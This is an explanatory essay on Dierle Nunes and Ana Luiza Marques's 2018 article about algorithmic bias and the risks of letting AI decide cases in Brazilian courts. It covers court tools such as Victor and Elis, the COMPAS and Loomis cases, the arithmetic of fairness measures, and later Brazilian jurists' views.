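# Dierle Nunes and Ana Luiza Marques on algorithmic bias and machines making judicial decisions

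## The 2018 article and the courts it was written for

In November 2018, the Brazilian jurists Dierle Nunes and Ana Luiza Pinto Coelho Marques published "Inteligência artificial e direito processual: vieses algorítmicos e os riscos de atribuição de função ..." ("Artificial intelligence and procedural law: algorithmic bias and the risks of assigning decision-making functions to machines"). The article appeared in volume 285 of *Revista de Processo*, a Brazilian journal of procedural law, on pages 421 to 447. Brazilian courts were then starting to use their first machine-learning systems, and Nunes and Marques warned against letting such systems decide cases. Algorithmic bias, in the title, means a systematic skew in a system's outputs that disadvantages some people, whether it comes from the data, the design or the way people use the system. The decision-making function (*função decisória*)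 is the act of deciding a case or a disputed point in it, as distinct from sorting files, searching for precedents or drafting text.

Nunes is a professor at two universities in Minas Gerais, UFMG and PUC Minas, according to FGV's *Anais inteligência artificial* (2022). In 2018, Nunes also published in the same journal on how courts overrule precedents. Marques later contributed to *Inteligência artificial e direito processual* (2022), a collection edited by Nunes, Lucon and Wolkart. No free copy of their article seems to be online. Readers without access to the journal have to rely on works that quote the article, such as Roque and Santos's *Inteligência artificial na tomada de decisões judiciais* (2021), which reproduces its definition of an algorithm.

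### Almost 80 million cases

Brazilian courts had 78,691,031 cases pending at the end of 2018. Roque and Santos take the number from *Justiça em Números 2019*, the annual statistical report of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ). This national council oversees court administration and has since issued rules on the courts' use of AI. Excluding spending on retired staff, the courts cost R$76.8 billion to run, or 1.1% of Brazil's gross domestic product.

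The causes go back decades. Roque had listed many of them in an earlier article: too little money and staff, judges who manage courts without management training, generous rights of appeal, and a surge of litigation after the 1988 Constitution widened access to justice. Two others matter more for automation. The State keeps litigating points it has already lost in court, and weak rules for collective suits let one dispute become thousands or even millions of separate, nearly identical suits. A program that can find matching cases is clearly useful to a judge who faces the same pension question hundreds of times.

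Campos (2026) reported in *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* that new cases rose by 61% over 16 years, while the number of judges rose by only 18%, from 13,683 to 16,108.

The backlog today is about as large as it was when Nunes and Marques wrote. The CNJ's *Sumário Executivo Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) gives 80.6 million pending cases for December 2024, after a fall of 3.5 million in one year, the largest in the series. That implies roughly 84 million at the end of 2023. Courts then judged more cases in 2025 than they received, according to Nogueira's *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (2026). In June 2026, Edson Fachin, president of both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, cited 75 million cases while defending the courts' use of AI and promising that it would not replace judges, as reported in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário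 e cita 75 milhões de processos* (2026). Fachin's figure is a round number, so the December 2024 count is safer to compare with 2018. We can't infer much from either figure about whether AI has helped, because filings grew over the same years and the totals don't separate the two effects.

Automation also depended on electronic case files. A 2006 law, number 11,419, had given these a legal basis, and by 2021 four in five of the 77.3 million cases then pending were in electronic form. Tauk and Salomão (2023), in *Inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, explain that this left the courts with millions of pages of free text that a computer could store but could not sort, because petitions, defences and judgments are not organised into database fields. They say the courts turned to machines much more out of necessity than as a managerial choice. Both are judges, one of them on the Superior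 Court of Justice, so they are describing their own institution. Roque and Santos, who practise as lawyers, add that legal technology companies were presenting AI as a seductive way to clear mass litigation and cut costs.

### What court software did in 2018

The best-known system of the time was Victor, which the Supreme Federal Court built with the University of Brasília. The Court named it after Victor Nunes Leal, a former justice who had tried to organize its case law.

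Constitutional questions from lower courts usually reach the Court through an extraordinary appeal, which it hears only if the question matters beyond the parties to the case. Lawyers call this requirement general repercussion (*repercussão geral*). The Court gives each such question a numbered theme, and once it has ruled on a theme, the lower courts apply that ruling to other appeals that raise the same question. Someone therefore has to read every incoming appeal and work out which theme, if any, it belongs to, and Victor was meant to help with this task.

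Victor took over part of that reading. It worked from the digital case file, often a set of scanned pages. JOTA's *Processo e novas tecnologias nos tribunais* (2019) describes how the program turned images into text, separated the documents, classified each procedural document by type and then identified the general-repercussion theme. When Roque and Santos were writing in 2020, it could recognise 27 themes, far faster than the Court's staff could. It had not been trained to recognise appeals on other questions.

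Victor produced a label, and according to the official account the justices still made the decision. Salomão and Vargas (2022), in *Inteligência artificial no Judiciário. Riscos de um positivismo tecnológico*, repeat this account but stress that the claim that Victor has no influence on the decision comes from the Court itself. They also note that the label steers the appeal towards admission or rejection. If the Court has already ruled on theme X, the outcome of an appeal labelled "theme X" is largely set before a justice opens it.

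Other courts had given software tasks closer to judging. In February 2018 the state court of Rondônia, in the Amazon, began using Sinapses, a neural-network system with a database of tens of thousands of orders and judgments. It identified the subject of a case, picked out earlier decisions that a judge might reuse, and suggested words as the judge typed. The CNJ later adopted Sinapses as the common platform for court AI. In Rio de Janeiro, a federal court used software on health claims to propose a settlement before a lawsuit got under way. Salomão and Vargas cite an estimate that this kept about 50,000 cases from going further in 2018 and saved between R$90 million and R$200 million.

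In November 2018, the month the article came out, the Eighth Civil Chamber of the Minas Gerais state court judged 280 cases with a single command, in less than a second. This is the hardest example to classify as a decision by judges or by software. A platform called Radar had found appeals whose requests it treated as identical. The reporting judges had drafted a standard opinion based on existing rulings of the higher courts and their own court, and the command applied it to the whole batch. People wrote the reasons and gave the command, but the program had grouped the 280 appeals, and a judgment that took less than a second left no time to check that they were alike. Salomão and Vargas call it judicial activity that AI carried out "in large part (or totally)". That seems about right for the grouping but too strong for the reasoning, which was human.

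When Nunes and Marques wrote their 2018 article, they had seen only a few examples of courts using AI. Tauk and Salomão date the courts' real interest in AI from 2019, and the survey they draw on counted 64 tools in 44 courts by 2022.

### How a classifier learns from past cases

Roque and Santos quote a passage from the article in which Nunes and Marques describe an algorithm as taking in data, following a fixed series of steps and returning a result. The example is a calculator that receives 2+2 and returns 4. Nunes and Marques add that the steps must come to an end, and that each must be simple enough for a person to carry out with pen and paper in a reasonable time. Someone must also define the correct relation between input and output precisely and unambiguously, because the algorithm makes no value judgement beyond its programming.

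A calculator easily meets that last condition, but a program that sorts appeals does not, because nobody can list in advance every wording a lawyer might use to raise a pension question. Machine learning avoids this problem by deriving the rule from examples. Tauk and Salomão describe the novelty as people teaching the machine instead of programming it. The most common method in Brazilian courts is supervised learning, which they found in 49% of the systems surveyed.

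First, people assemble training data by collecting past cases and labelling each with the right answer, for instance the theme to which court staff assigned it. The program then converts each text into numbers, in the simplest version by counting words. It gives every word a weight for each theme and adds up the weights each time a word appears. Suppose "pension" counts +2 for theme A and −1 for theme B, while "fuel" counts −1 for A and +3 for B. An appeal that uses "pension" three times and "fuel" once scores 5 for A and 0 for B, so the program assigns it to A. If the staff's label was B, the program shifts the weights a little, so that those words count more towards B and less towards A. It repeats this over thousands of files until its results mostly match the labels. Finally, the developers test it on files that were not used in training and measure how often it agrees with the human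 answer.

Neural networks such as those in Victor and Sinapses use many layers of sums like these. Every step still fits the article's pen-and-paper definition, though there are too many to work through by hand. No person writes the rule, because the weights come from past cases. A high accuracy score therefore means that the program usually agrees with whoever labelled those cases. If the staff in 2015 regularly put a certain kind of claim under the wrong theme, a classifier that does the same will score well.

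The label a model learns to predict can be almost anything a court has on record. Bem-te-vi, a later system at the Superior Labour Court, was trained on two years of each justice's decided cases. It predicts which assistant knows the subject best, which is a matter of office management. It uses the same technique to predict whether a panel or a single justice will decide the appeal, and to predict the answer to a question of law, whether the appeal meets *transcendência*, a condition for the court to hear it.

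The boundary between sorting and deciding therefore depends on the law rather than the technique, and it existed long before courts used AI. Under article 93, XIV, of the Constitution, judges may delegate to court staff administrative acts and routine steps "without decisional character". Sorting a file is such an act, because it binds nobody and a judge can move the file. A decision changes the parties' position, needs reasons and is in principle open to challenge. Decision support falls between the two, with a system informing or preparing a decision that a human judge then makes. Most of the tools of 2018 did either sorting or decision support. Even sorting can affect the parties, though. When the higher courts select a repetitive question for judgment, other cases that raise it can be suspended, and under article 1,037 of the Code of Civil Procedure a party whose case is different must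 show the difference for it to resume.

### The right to be heard and the duty to give reasons

The argument against machine decisions rests mainly on two rules of Brazilian procedure. In a master's dissertation at the University of Coimbra, Araujo lists both among the procedural rights that AI in the courts affects, along with public proceedings and the right to a judge designated by law.

One is the *contraditório*, literally the "adversarial principle", which in Brazil gives parties a right to be heard, to influence the decision and not to be surprised by its grounds. The Constitution guarantees it in article 5, LV, and the Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 spells it out. Under article 9, a judge may not decide against a party without hearing that party first, except in a few situations such as urgent interim relief. Under article 10, a judge at any level of court may not base a decision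 on a ground the parties have had no opportunity to comment on, even one the judge could raise without being asked. For example, a judge who notices that a claim is out of time, when neither side has mentioned it, must put the point to them before ruling on it.

The scope of article 10 was in dispute when Nunes and Marques published their paper. In 2015 the national school for judges, ENFAM, had issued interpretive statements on the new Code, one of which reads "ground" as the facts behind a claim, excluding their legal classification. Tessari (2018) contrasted those statements with the Code's principles in *As contradições entre os enunciados da ENFAM e os princípios do contraditório e da não surpresa*, published in the same journal a few months before Nunes and Marques's paper. The disagreement directly affects the use of court software. Under ENFAM's reading, a judge who adopts a legal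 theme suggested by a classifier need not put it to the parties. The broader reading, which follows the wording of article 10 more closely, requires the judge to do so whenever the theme introduces a ground they have not discussed.

The other rule is the duty to give reasons. Article 93, IX, of the Constitution requires every court to state the grounds of every decision, on pain of nullity. For a long time that left open how much reasoning was enough, and the 2015 Code answers in the negative: article 489, paragraph 1, lists six ways in which a decision fails to count as reasoned. A judge falls short by:

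- citing or paraphrasing a statute without explaining its connection with the case;
- using a vague legal concept without explaining why it applies;
- giving reasons that would justify any other decision;
- leaving unanswered an argument that could, in theory, overturn the conclusion;
- invoking a precedent without identifying its determining grounds and showing that the case fits them;
- refusing to follow a precedent that a party has invoked without showing that the case is different or that the precedent no longer stands.

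The fifth item is the difficult one to satisfy for a batch of 280 cases. The Code does not forbid standard opinions, and the same reasons can be used for every case if the cases are alike. But the judge has to show that the reasons fit each case, and a classifier outputs only a theme number, perhaps with a score, which does not show this. A party who receives a decision with any of the six defects can file a motion for clarification (*embargos de declaração*) with the same judge, since article 1,022 treats the defect as an omission, and can also seek to have the decision annulled on appeal.

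## The case against letting machines decide

Two later works preserve enough of the 2018 article to reconstruct its argument. Flores and Santos (2021), in *Direito e inteligência artificial*, quote its account of how bias arises and give the journal's page numbers. Neves (2024), in *A (in)viabilidade da função decisória da Inteligência Artificial*, quotes its discussion of an American risk score. Neves also paraphrases its position on transparency, on the rights of the parties and on the work that courts may give to software. The argument has five premises:

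1. Anyone who builds a model has to choose which information to give it. Every model therefore has blind spots, and these reflect its maker's aims and priorities. Flores and Santos quote this from pages 424 and 425.
2. The data come from an unequal society. If they contain discriminatory patterns, an accurate classifier will reproduce them. Flores and Santos quote this from the same pages.
3. Mathematics makes the result look impartial. In a passage that Neves quotes, Nunes and Marques describe biased and opaque calculations as camouflaged by the "security" of mathematics.
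4. Parties can use the *contraditório* and their right to a full defence only if they know the assumptions behind a judgment. In Neves's paraphrase, a court that relies on a method hidden from them violates both guarantees.
5. A human judge has to give reasons, so the people affected can challenge even a biased ruling. Neves attributes this to Nunes and Marques too, but cites a text of 2019 that is missing from the dissertation's list of references. It may not come from the article.

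According to Neves's paraphrase, Nunes and Marques conclude that courts should not use AI to decide cases in the current context. They would allow it for advisory and organisational work and for analysing patterns of litigation.

### How bias gets into a model

A model's blind spots are often harmless, but some can lead its users to misjudge people. Ávila and Corazza (2022), in *Os vieses algorítmicos na função decisória dos sistemas de inteligência artificial*, take two examples from the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Google Maps shows the world as roads, tunnels and bridges and leaves out buildings, which do not matter to a driver. A model that rated teachers in Washington's schools relied largely on pupils' test scores and left out how well teachers engaged a class or helped pupils with trouble at home. Administrators could quickly find teachers who seemed weak, but they risked misjudging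 some of them.

Court software involves the same kind of choice. Whoever decides that a program should sort appeals by wording alone also decides which litigants it will serve badly, because the program cannot take account of a fact that a lawyer left out or described in unusual terms.

Nunes and Marques rely on University of Oxford research to argue that an *accurate* classifier repeats the discrimination in its training data. This premise is less intuitive, because people usually think of bias as a kind of error. For instance, if judges had for years awarded domestic workers less than office workers for the same injury, a program that closed the gap would score worse in testing than one that continued it.

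Collecting more cases from the same judges would not help. According to Neves, Nunes and Marques hold that the quality of the data matters more than the quantity.

Nunes and Marques describe algorithmic bias as machines behaving in ways that reflect human values implicit in the programming (p. 426, quoted in Flores and Santos). This description fits bias from design choices better than bias from data. A skewed sample can produce skewed results even if nobody involved holds a biased value. For example, a court might have digitised only its recent files, when the older ones concerned a different kind of claimant.

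Bias can also come from the way people use a system. Ávila and Corazza cite O'Neil's account of a feedback loop in sentencing. A model rates people as dangerous because of their circumstances, the sentence makes those circumstances worse, and later data seem to confirm the rating. Ávila and Corazza see a similar danger in Brazilian databases of precedents. If a court builds one uncritically, judges may keep repeating old mistakes, and parties may find it harder to show that their case is different.

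### COMPAS, ProPublica and Loomis

Nunes and Marques examine one foreign case in the quoted passages, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The American company Northpointe developed it to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In *Uso del algoritmo COMPAS en el proceso penal*, Roa Avella, Sanabria-Moyano and Dinas-Hurtado (2022) write that it uses a 137-question survey, an interview and the person's criminal record. It produces a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 10. Northpointe presented COMPAS as an aid to correctional staff trying to prevent reoffending, but judges in some states also consulted it when sentencing.

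Nunes and Marques make three criticisms in the passage that Neves quotes. Northpointe published the questions but kept the calculation secret, so defendants could not know why they had scored high or low. The survey asked about convicted relatives and neighbours, school performance and contact with drug users. It did not ask about race, but such questions pick out people who are poor and mostly black. The score also rested on correlations that had not been scientifically confirmed.

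The last criticism applies more to punishment than to prediction. A correlation can be good enough for prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. It is a much poorer reason to punish someone, because a defendant has no control over, for example, a neighbour's conviction, however well it predicts.

ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, tested COMPAS in 2016. Its journalists took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Ávila and Corazza report that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of the black defendants.

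Northpointe replied that the scores were equally accurate for both races, because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which ones measured fairness.

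The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on the secrecy of COMPAS in the same year, in *State v. Loomis*. A corrections officer had included a COMPAS assessment in the report for Loomis's sentencing. The trial judge relied partly on it in sentencing him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis argued that this breached due process. The method was a trade secret, so the defence could not check that the sentence rested on accurate information, and the score described groups rather than the individual.

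The court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that Loomis could check the survey answers and the criminal record for mistakes. But it ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and that judges had to receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses.

Nunes and Marques's criticism of the secret calculation applies directly to that reasoning. A defendant can confirm that a neighbour has a conviction and still not know whether that answer raised the score by one point, by four, or not at all. Without knowing this, the defendant can contest little except the facts, which may not be in dispute. *Loomis* concerns American due process and does not bind Brazilian courts, whose rules expressly give parties a say on the grounds of a decision.

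### What "removing" bias would mean

An invented example, not from Nunes and Marques, shows why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Two groups have 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags as dangerous 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
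| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Among people who will never commit another crime, those in group A are four times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in group B. This disparity follows from the groups' different rates of reoffending. Nobody programmed it, and it can arise even if the tool has no data on group membership.

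Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders that the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then:

*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* and *v* both at 0.6, the first two terms multiply to 0.4. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false flag rates are 40% and 10%. If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the false flag rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

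A court could insist on a 10% rate of false flags for both groups, but it would have to give something up. To meet that limit while keeping the share of flagged people who reoffend at 60%, the tool could flag only 125 people in group A, 75 of them reoffenders. It would then catch 15% of group A's reoffenders instead of 60%. If the developers instead found a way to keep catching 300 reoffenders in group A with only 50 false flags, about 86% of flagged people there would reoffend, against 60% in group B. Judges would then have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the group.

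So "removing" bias has no definite meaning until someone decides which rates should be equal. A programmer can carry out that decision, but it is a legal and political one because it determines how the burden of mistakes is shared. Freitas (2025) quotes an earlier claim that a correctly designed predictive model will be impartial and free of bias. In the example, "correctly designed" has two reasonable meanings, and no imperfect tool can satisfy both when the groups differ.

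The starting rates of 50% and 20% are also suspect, because researchers usually observe arrests or charges rather than crimes. If the police watch group A more closely, part of the difference between the rates comes from policing, and the data are again biased even though all the arithmetic is right.

The same arithmetic applies to software that sorts appeals. Suppose half of the appeals from one type of claimant raise a repetitive question, and a fifth of those from another type do. A classifier that is equally good for both types on the two measures above will wrongly group distinctive cases from the first type with the repetitive ones at four times the rate of those from the second. Those claimants then have to show that their case is different, which takes time and adds to their legal fees.

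### Opacity as a separate objection

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, as Northpointe did, or because it is too complex to follow. Ávila and Corazza point out that programmers may know the algorithm and still be unable to tell what led it to a particular result. A court can address secrecy by refusing to buy the product or by ordering the owner to disclose it. Disclosure does little about complexity, because a party who receives a list of several million weights still has no reasoning to respond to.

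Opacity would be a problem even without bias. A program might decide 99 cases in 100 correctly and spread its mistakes evenly across all groups. The party in the hundredth case would still lose wrongly, without knowing why or being able to point to the mistake. Each party has an individual right to the *contraditório*, and the program's high average accuracy does not make up for losing that right. This is the strongest part of Nunes and Marques's case because it does not depend on disputed statistics about discrimination.

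Judges must also give reasons for their decisions. Mattar and Martins (2020), in *A (in)constitucionalidade da aplicação da inteligência artificial no processo decisório*, report that a later work by Nunes, Bahia and Pedron treats this duty as a protection against arbitrary judging. A score or theme number alone does not provide that protection. Written reasons at least give the losing party something to challenge on appeal, even though human judges also have biases and may not state their real reasons.

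### Permitted tasks and safeguards

COMPAS exposes a problem with the line Nunes and Marques draw between deciding and advising. In *Loomis*, a human judge passed the sentence and the software only advised, so if courts may use AI for any advisory function, they may use the system that Nunes and Marques condemn. Their position is consistent only if the ban on hidden methods also covers advice that influences a decision. Their premise about the *contraditório* supports this wider reading, because a party needs to answer whatever influenced the judge, even if the judge made the final decision.

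Neves uses Daniel Boeing's classification of programs, which helps to place the difficult cases. Some programs find precedents and documents for the judge. Others extract the parties' arguments and may suggest a decision, and a third kind would issue the decision itself. Searching is fairly safe because the judge still has to build the reasoning, but the judge may never see a precedent that the search misses. A suggested decision is riskier. The judge can reject it, but Boeing notes that a judge who accepts it contributes less. On the wider reading, courts could use such drafts only if the parties knew about them and could respond to their contents.

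Nunes and Marques did not permanently rule out machine decisions. According to Neves, they wanted a broad debate first about how to train the systems to reduce bias as far as possible. They also asked for outside supervision and for mechanisms to make algorithms transparent to the public as well as to specialists. They warned against adopting a system for purely quantitative reasons such as speed, because biased decisions could then become impossible to dispute. Flores and Santos also report that Nunes and Marques called for careful adoption and exhaustive debate (p. 430).

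These proposals don't specify who runs the debate, what exactly a court must publish, or who may inspect the system. Ávila and Corazza collect more concrete measures. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament said it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life, and proposed that advanced robots record every step of their logic. The same year, the AI Now Institute in New York recommended that core public agencies, including those responsible for criminal justice, stop using systems that outsiders cannot examine.

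Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, number 13,709 of 2018, already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing and ask for clear information about the criteria. This remedy has two gaps for litigants. The information is subject to trade secrecy, which was the difficulty with COMPAS, and the word "solely" seems to exclude decisions that a judge signs after reading a machine's suggestion.

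### If the system were accurate and explainable

New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment comes closer to what Nunes and Marques asked for. It estimates whether a defendant released before trial will reoffend or fail to appear in court. According to an account cited by Ávila and Corazza, a published report described the tool in enough detail for specialists to confirm that it did not use race, gender or possible proxies for them. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 16% after the state reformed its bail system with the tool's help, but the reform included other changes, so the drop can't be attributed to the tool alone.

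This kind of openness answers most of the objection about opacity. Defence lawyers can see which factors count and by how much, and can argue that a factor should not count in their client's case. Openness does not settle the objection about bias, because leaving race out of the inputs does not make error rates equal, as the example of the two groups shows. But it does let people see the unequal rates and argue about them. Greater accuracy also helps, because the gap narrows as false flags become rarer.

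The duty to give reasons is harder to satisfy, because explaining an output is different from justifying it legally. Neves draws on Afonso Fröhlich's distinction between the reasoning that leads a judge to a decision and the reasoning that justifies it in law. A program might accurately explain that it chose a theme because the word "pension" appeared three times, but that explanation gives no legal ground for deciding the case.

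Suppose a program wrote a full judgment, applied the precedents to the facts and answered every argument that could change the outcome. Language models can already produce text of this kind. If the text were sound and the parties had been able to comment on its grounds, the premises about opacity and reasons would give little basis for excluding it. This fits the wording Neves reports, in which the ban applies "in the current context" because of the lack of transparency.

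A permanent ban would need a premise about who may hold judicial power. Ávila and Corazza quote a *New York Times* article in which Ellora Israni begins to supply one. She writes that judges have legal training, take ethical oaths and must account for their reasoning in published opinions, and that none of this is true of the programmers of COMPAS. Better software would not remove this objection, because it concerns responsibility for the decision.

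## Where other jurists agree and disagree

Hardly any Brazilian jurist wants a machine to replace the judge. Rossetti (2025), in *Riscos do uso de algoritmos de inteligência artificial*, quotes another jurist, Pires, who called opinion on this point unanimous and then asked whether replacement might still be the next step. Jurists disagree about how close software may come to making the decision, and whether it could make judges fairer.

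### From prohibition to correction

Sales, Coutinho and Paraiso (2021), in *Inteligência artificial e decisão judicial*, stay closest to Nunes and Marques. They take their account of blind spots and biased data from the 2018 article, but concede that judges are biased too, so bias alone is no reason to prefer a person to a machine. For them, the difference is the duty to give reasons. Following the Spanish jurist Jordi Nieva Fenoll, they hold that a program cannot weigh competing arguments and so can only make suggestions. They conclude that courts may use machines for clerical and repetitive work but not for judging.

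This extends the 2018 argument more than it rebuts it. The 2018 argument is also dated in one respect, because with language models it depends less on whether a machine can produce reasons and more on whether a judge may adopt them.

Roque and Santos are more willing than Nunes and Marques to allow AI in judicial decisions, on three conditions. A court must state in its decision that it used AI. A human must be able to review anything a machine decides, because the Constitution gives people access to judges. And when a party files a motion for clarification against an AI-assisted decision, the judge must rule on the motion without the tool, or the ruling is void.

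The third condition is the most original. A party who files a motion complaining that a decision ignored an argument gains nothing if the same program overlooks the argument again and rejects the motion. The Superior Court of Justice does not admit such motions against rulings on whether an appeal to it may go forward, so Roque and Santos argue that this case law has to change where AI is involved. They would also limit the tools to repetitive cases and leave new questions to people.

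Nunes and Marques's demand for human review goes beyond what data protection law requires. Article 20 of that law originally gave people the right to have a person review an automated decision. Law 13,853 of 2019 removed the reference to a person, so another program could in principle carry out the review.

Roque and Santos cite Nunes and Marques as support but set a different condition for letting machines decide. Nunes and Marques would keep machines out of deciding until the systems are transparent, while Roque and Santos would accept some machine decisions if a human can undo them. It is unclear how many they would accept, because elsewhere in the same article they limit software to side tasks such as research.

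Unlike Nunes and Marques, Fritz (2021) argues in *É necessário utilizar a inteligência artificial para mitigar heurísticas e vieses cognitivos* that courts need AI to reduce existing discrimination. Fritz's reason is that judges rely on mental shortcuts that can lead to discriminatory decisions. But developers and courts must, on this view, follow the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's criteria for fair procedure, which include consistency, suppression of bias, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes.

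Nunes sat on the board that approved this master's dissertation in September 2021, though its abstract does not mention the 2018 article. A tool that met Leventhal's criteria would have much of what Nunes and Marques asked for. The dissertation and the article differ mostly on whether courts need such a tool or should be wary of it.

Lopes (2025) rejects the same hope in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*. The article is about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and is not a reply to Nunes and Marques. Lopes accepts that bias affects how judges set bail, assess witnesses and pass sentence, but denies that human and machine bias are equally bad.

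### Comparing a machine with a biased judge

André Luengo and José Eduardo dos Santos discuss the best-known evidence against human judges, a study of parole decisions in Israel, in a paper in *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias V* (2026), a conference volume from CONPEDI, Brazil's national council for postgraduate research in law. In the study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed more than a thousand decisions that eight judges made over fifty days. The judges granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break, almost none by the end of the session, and about 65% again after the next break.

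If tiredness caused the drop, some prisoners stayed in prison because of the time of day. Critics reply that the cases did not come up in random order, which could explain part of the drop. Luengo and Santos accept that the objection has a factual basis, but they think it shows that judges need help and supervision, not replacement.

Lopes gives three reasons for treating machine bias as worse than human bias. People who have to justify a decision often adjust it to fit reasons they can defend, but software does not. Software can also repeat one error on a large scale. Lopes's example is Horizon, an accounting system whose faulty data led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. Finally, a judge who consults a biased tool may rely on it too much, and the judge's own biases remain.

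The point about scale is the strongest. Judges with different prejudices make different errors, while a program they all use makes the same error in every court. In principle a uniform error is easier to find and fix, but British prosecutions based on faulty data from the Post Office's Horizon software went on for 16 years.

The evidence on the last point is mixed. Lopes cites research on bail in which judges were more likely to override the algorithm and impose stricter conditions when the defendant was Black, and concludes that decision support may make bias worse. But in those cases the disparity arose because judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and following it would have been less harsh on Black defendants.

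A fair comparison would have the same cases decided by judges alone, by judges who see the tool's output, and by the tool alone. For bail or parole, researchers could then check who reoffended, though only among people a judge released. Researchers can't run this check on most Brazilian court tools, because no later event shows which theme an appeal "really" belonged to. They would need substitutes, such as how often two judges agree on the same file, how often a higher court reverses them, and whether these rates differ between types of litigant.

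Neither Lopes nor Luengo and Santos report a comparison of this kind for Brazil, and Fritz's dissertation is a literature review. Whether machines would be better or worse than Brazilian judges is therefore unproven.

Another argument for automation is that people convicted of the same crime can receive quite different sentences, whereas a program would treat like cases alike. Luengo and Santos partly accept this argument but prefer to rely on the binding precedents already provided for in article 927 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Rossetti reports the opposite worry, that a program trained on past rulings will keep repeating them and case law will stop developing.

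### When support turns into decision

Luengo and Santos divide a judge's work into three stages. In the first, the judge examines the evidence. Software may sort documents or point out inconsistencies in statements, but it may not assess a witness's credibility. In the second, the judge forms a conviction and decides. They would ban AI even as support at this stage, because weighing principles requires someone who can answer morally for the result. In the third, the judge writes the decision, and software may help with the text if the judge supplies the reasons. They argue that a judge who signs a machine's reasons only ratifies them, and so breaches the constitutional duty to give reasons.

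Luengo and Santos propose a stricter ban than the 2018 article, in which Nunes and Marques objected to machine decisions "in the current context". Luengo and Santos say that no technical progress could make such decisions acceptable. A permanent ban needs a premise about who may judge, and they supply one.

However, the scheme assumes that the judge decides before the software writes. Elis, a program at the state court of Pernambuco, reverses this sequence. According to Tauk and Salomão, it screens new tax-collection suits and, if it finds no inconsistencies, drafts the order and sends it to the judge for checking. José Faustino Macêdo, a judge in the tax court that uses Elis, has said that in a way the program decides. Sales and colleagues report that he also said the machine could replace the judge completely if there were no need to log in and check the result.

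A great deal therefore depends on whether judges really check. Rossetti lists anchoring among the risks and describes it as a tendency to accept a machine's result because it seems scientific. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a literature review without an experiment, in a single paragraph that relies on other jurists. Rossetti also merges two effects. Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment, and it can affect even people who know that the suggestion is unreliable. The habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself is called automation bias.

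Lopes reviews research on automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine missed it, or follow its advice without considering other evidence. A heavy workload makes both more likely, even among people who don't much trust the system. That is worrying for courts with a backlog as large as Brazil's, although the research did not test Brazilian judges.

Fear of blame can have the same effect. Kelly Hannah-Moffat interviewed more than a hundred legal practitioners in Canada, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, about risk scores. They routinely admitted that the scores did not predict reliably, but preferred to use them because this made them less likely to be blamed if something went wrong.

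Each of these causes needs its own remedy. Teaching judges about a tool's errors may reduce automation bias. To reduce anchoring, a court could have judges note a provisional view before they open the draft. Neither measure would help much with a judge who follows the tool to avoid blame.

Courts also can't measure the problem by counting how often judges change a draft. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong, and the judges correct ten of those 50. The 99% acceptance rate makes the program look excellent, but the judges have missed 40 errors. To discover this, a court would need other judges to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts.

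The rule that Roque and Santos propose for motions for clarification would provide such a check in individual cases. But the judge who rules on the motion has usually signed the original decision and may be reluctant to depart from it. A party can also invoke the rule only after finding out that the court used AI.

### The 2022 survey of court systems

Tauk and Salomão conclude that the AI systems in Brazilian courts respect ethical principles, including transparency and non-discrimination. They rely on a survey that a research centre at FGV published in April 2022. It found 64 tools across the CNJ, the higher courts, and federal, state and labour courts, including some still being planned or built. For each tool, it recorded the team, technology, data, evaluation and monitoring. Internal teams of judges, staff and contractors were responsible for 91% of the projects, outside teams for 6%,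 and mixed teams for the rest.

Most of the tools sorted files or automated routine steps. A smaller group helped prepare decisions, for example by finding case law or suggesting simple rulings. Tauk and Salomão write that none of the tools interpreted statutes, built legal arguments or made decisions. They accept that machine learning can be opaque, but think the risk to the parties is low because the tools deal with simple matters and a judge reviews the results.

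The high share of internal projects supports part of this conclusion. A court that owns its software can open it to inspection, so the trade secrecy that protected COMPAS should rarely be an obstacle.

The claim that the matters are simple is less convincing. Argos in Espírito Santo and Midas in Paraíba support decisions on free legal aid. These decisions may be easy to draft, but a person who is wrongly refused may be unable to afford a lawsuit. Applicants are also likely to be poor, so bias in these tools would harm some of the people Nunes and Marques were most concerned about.

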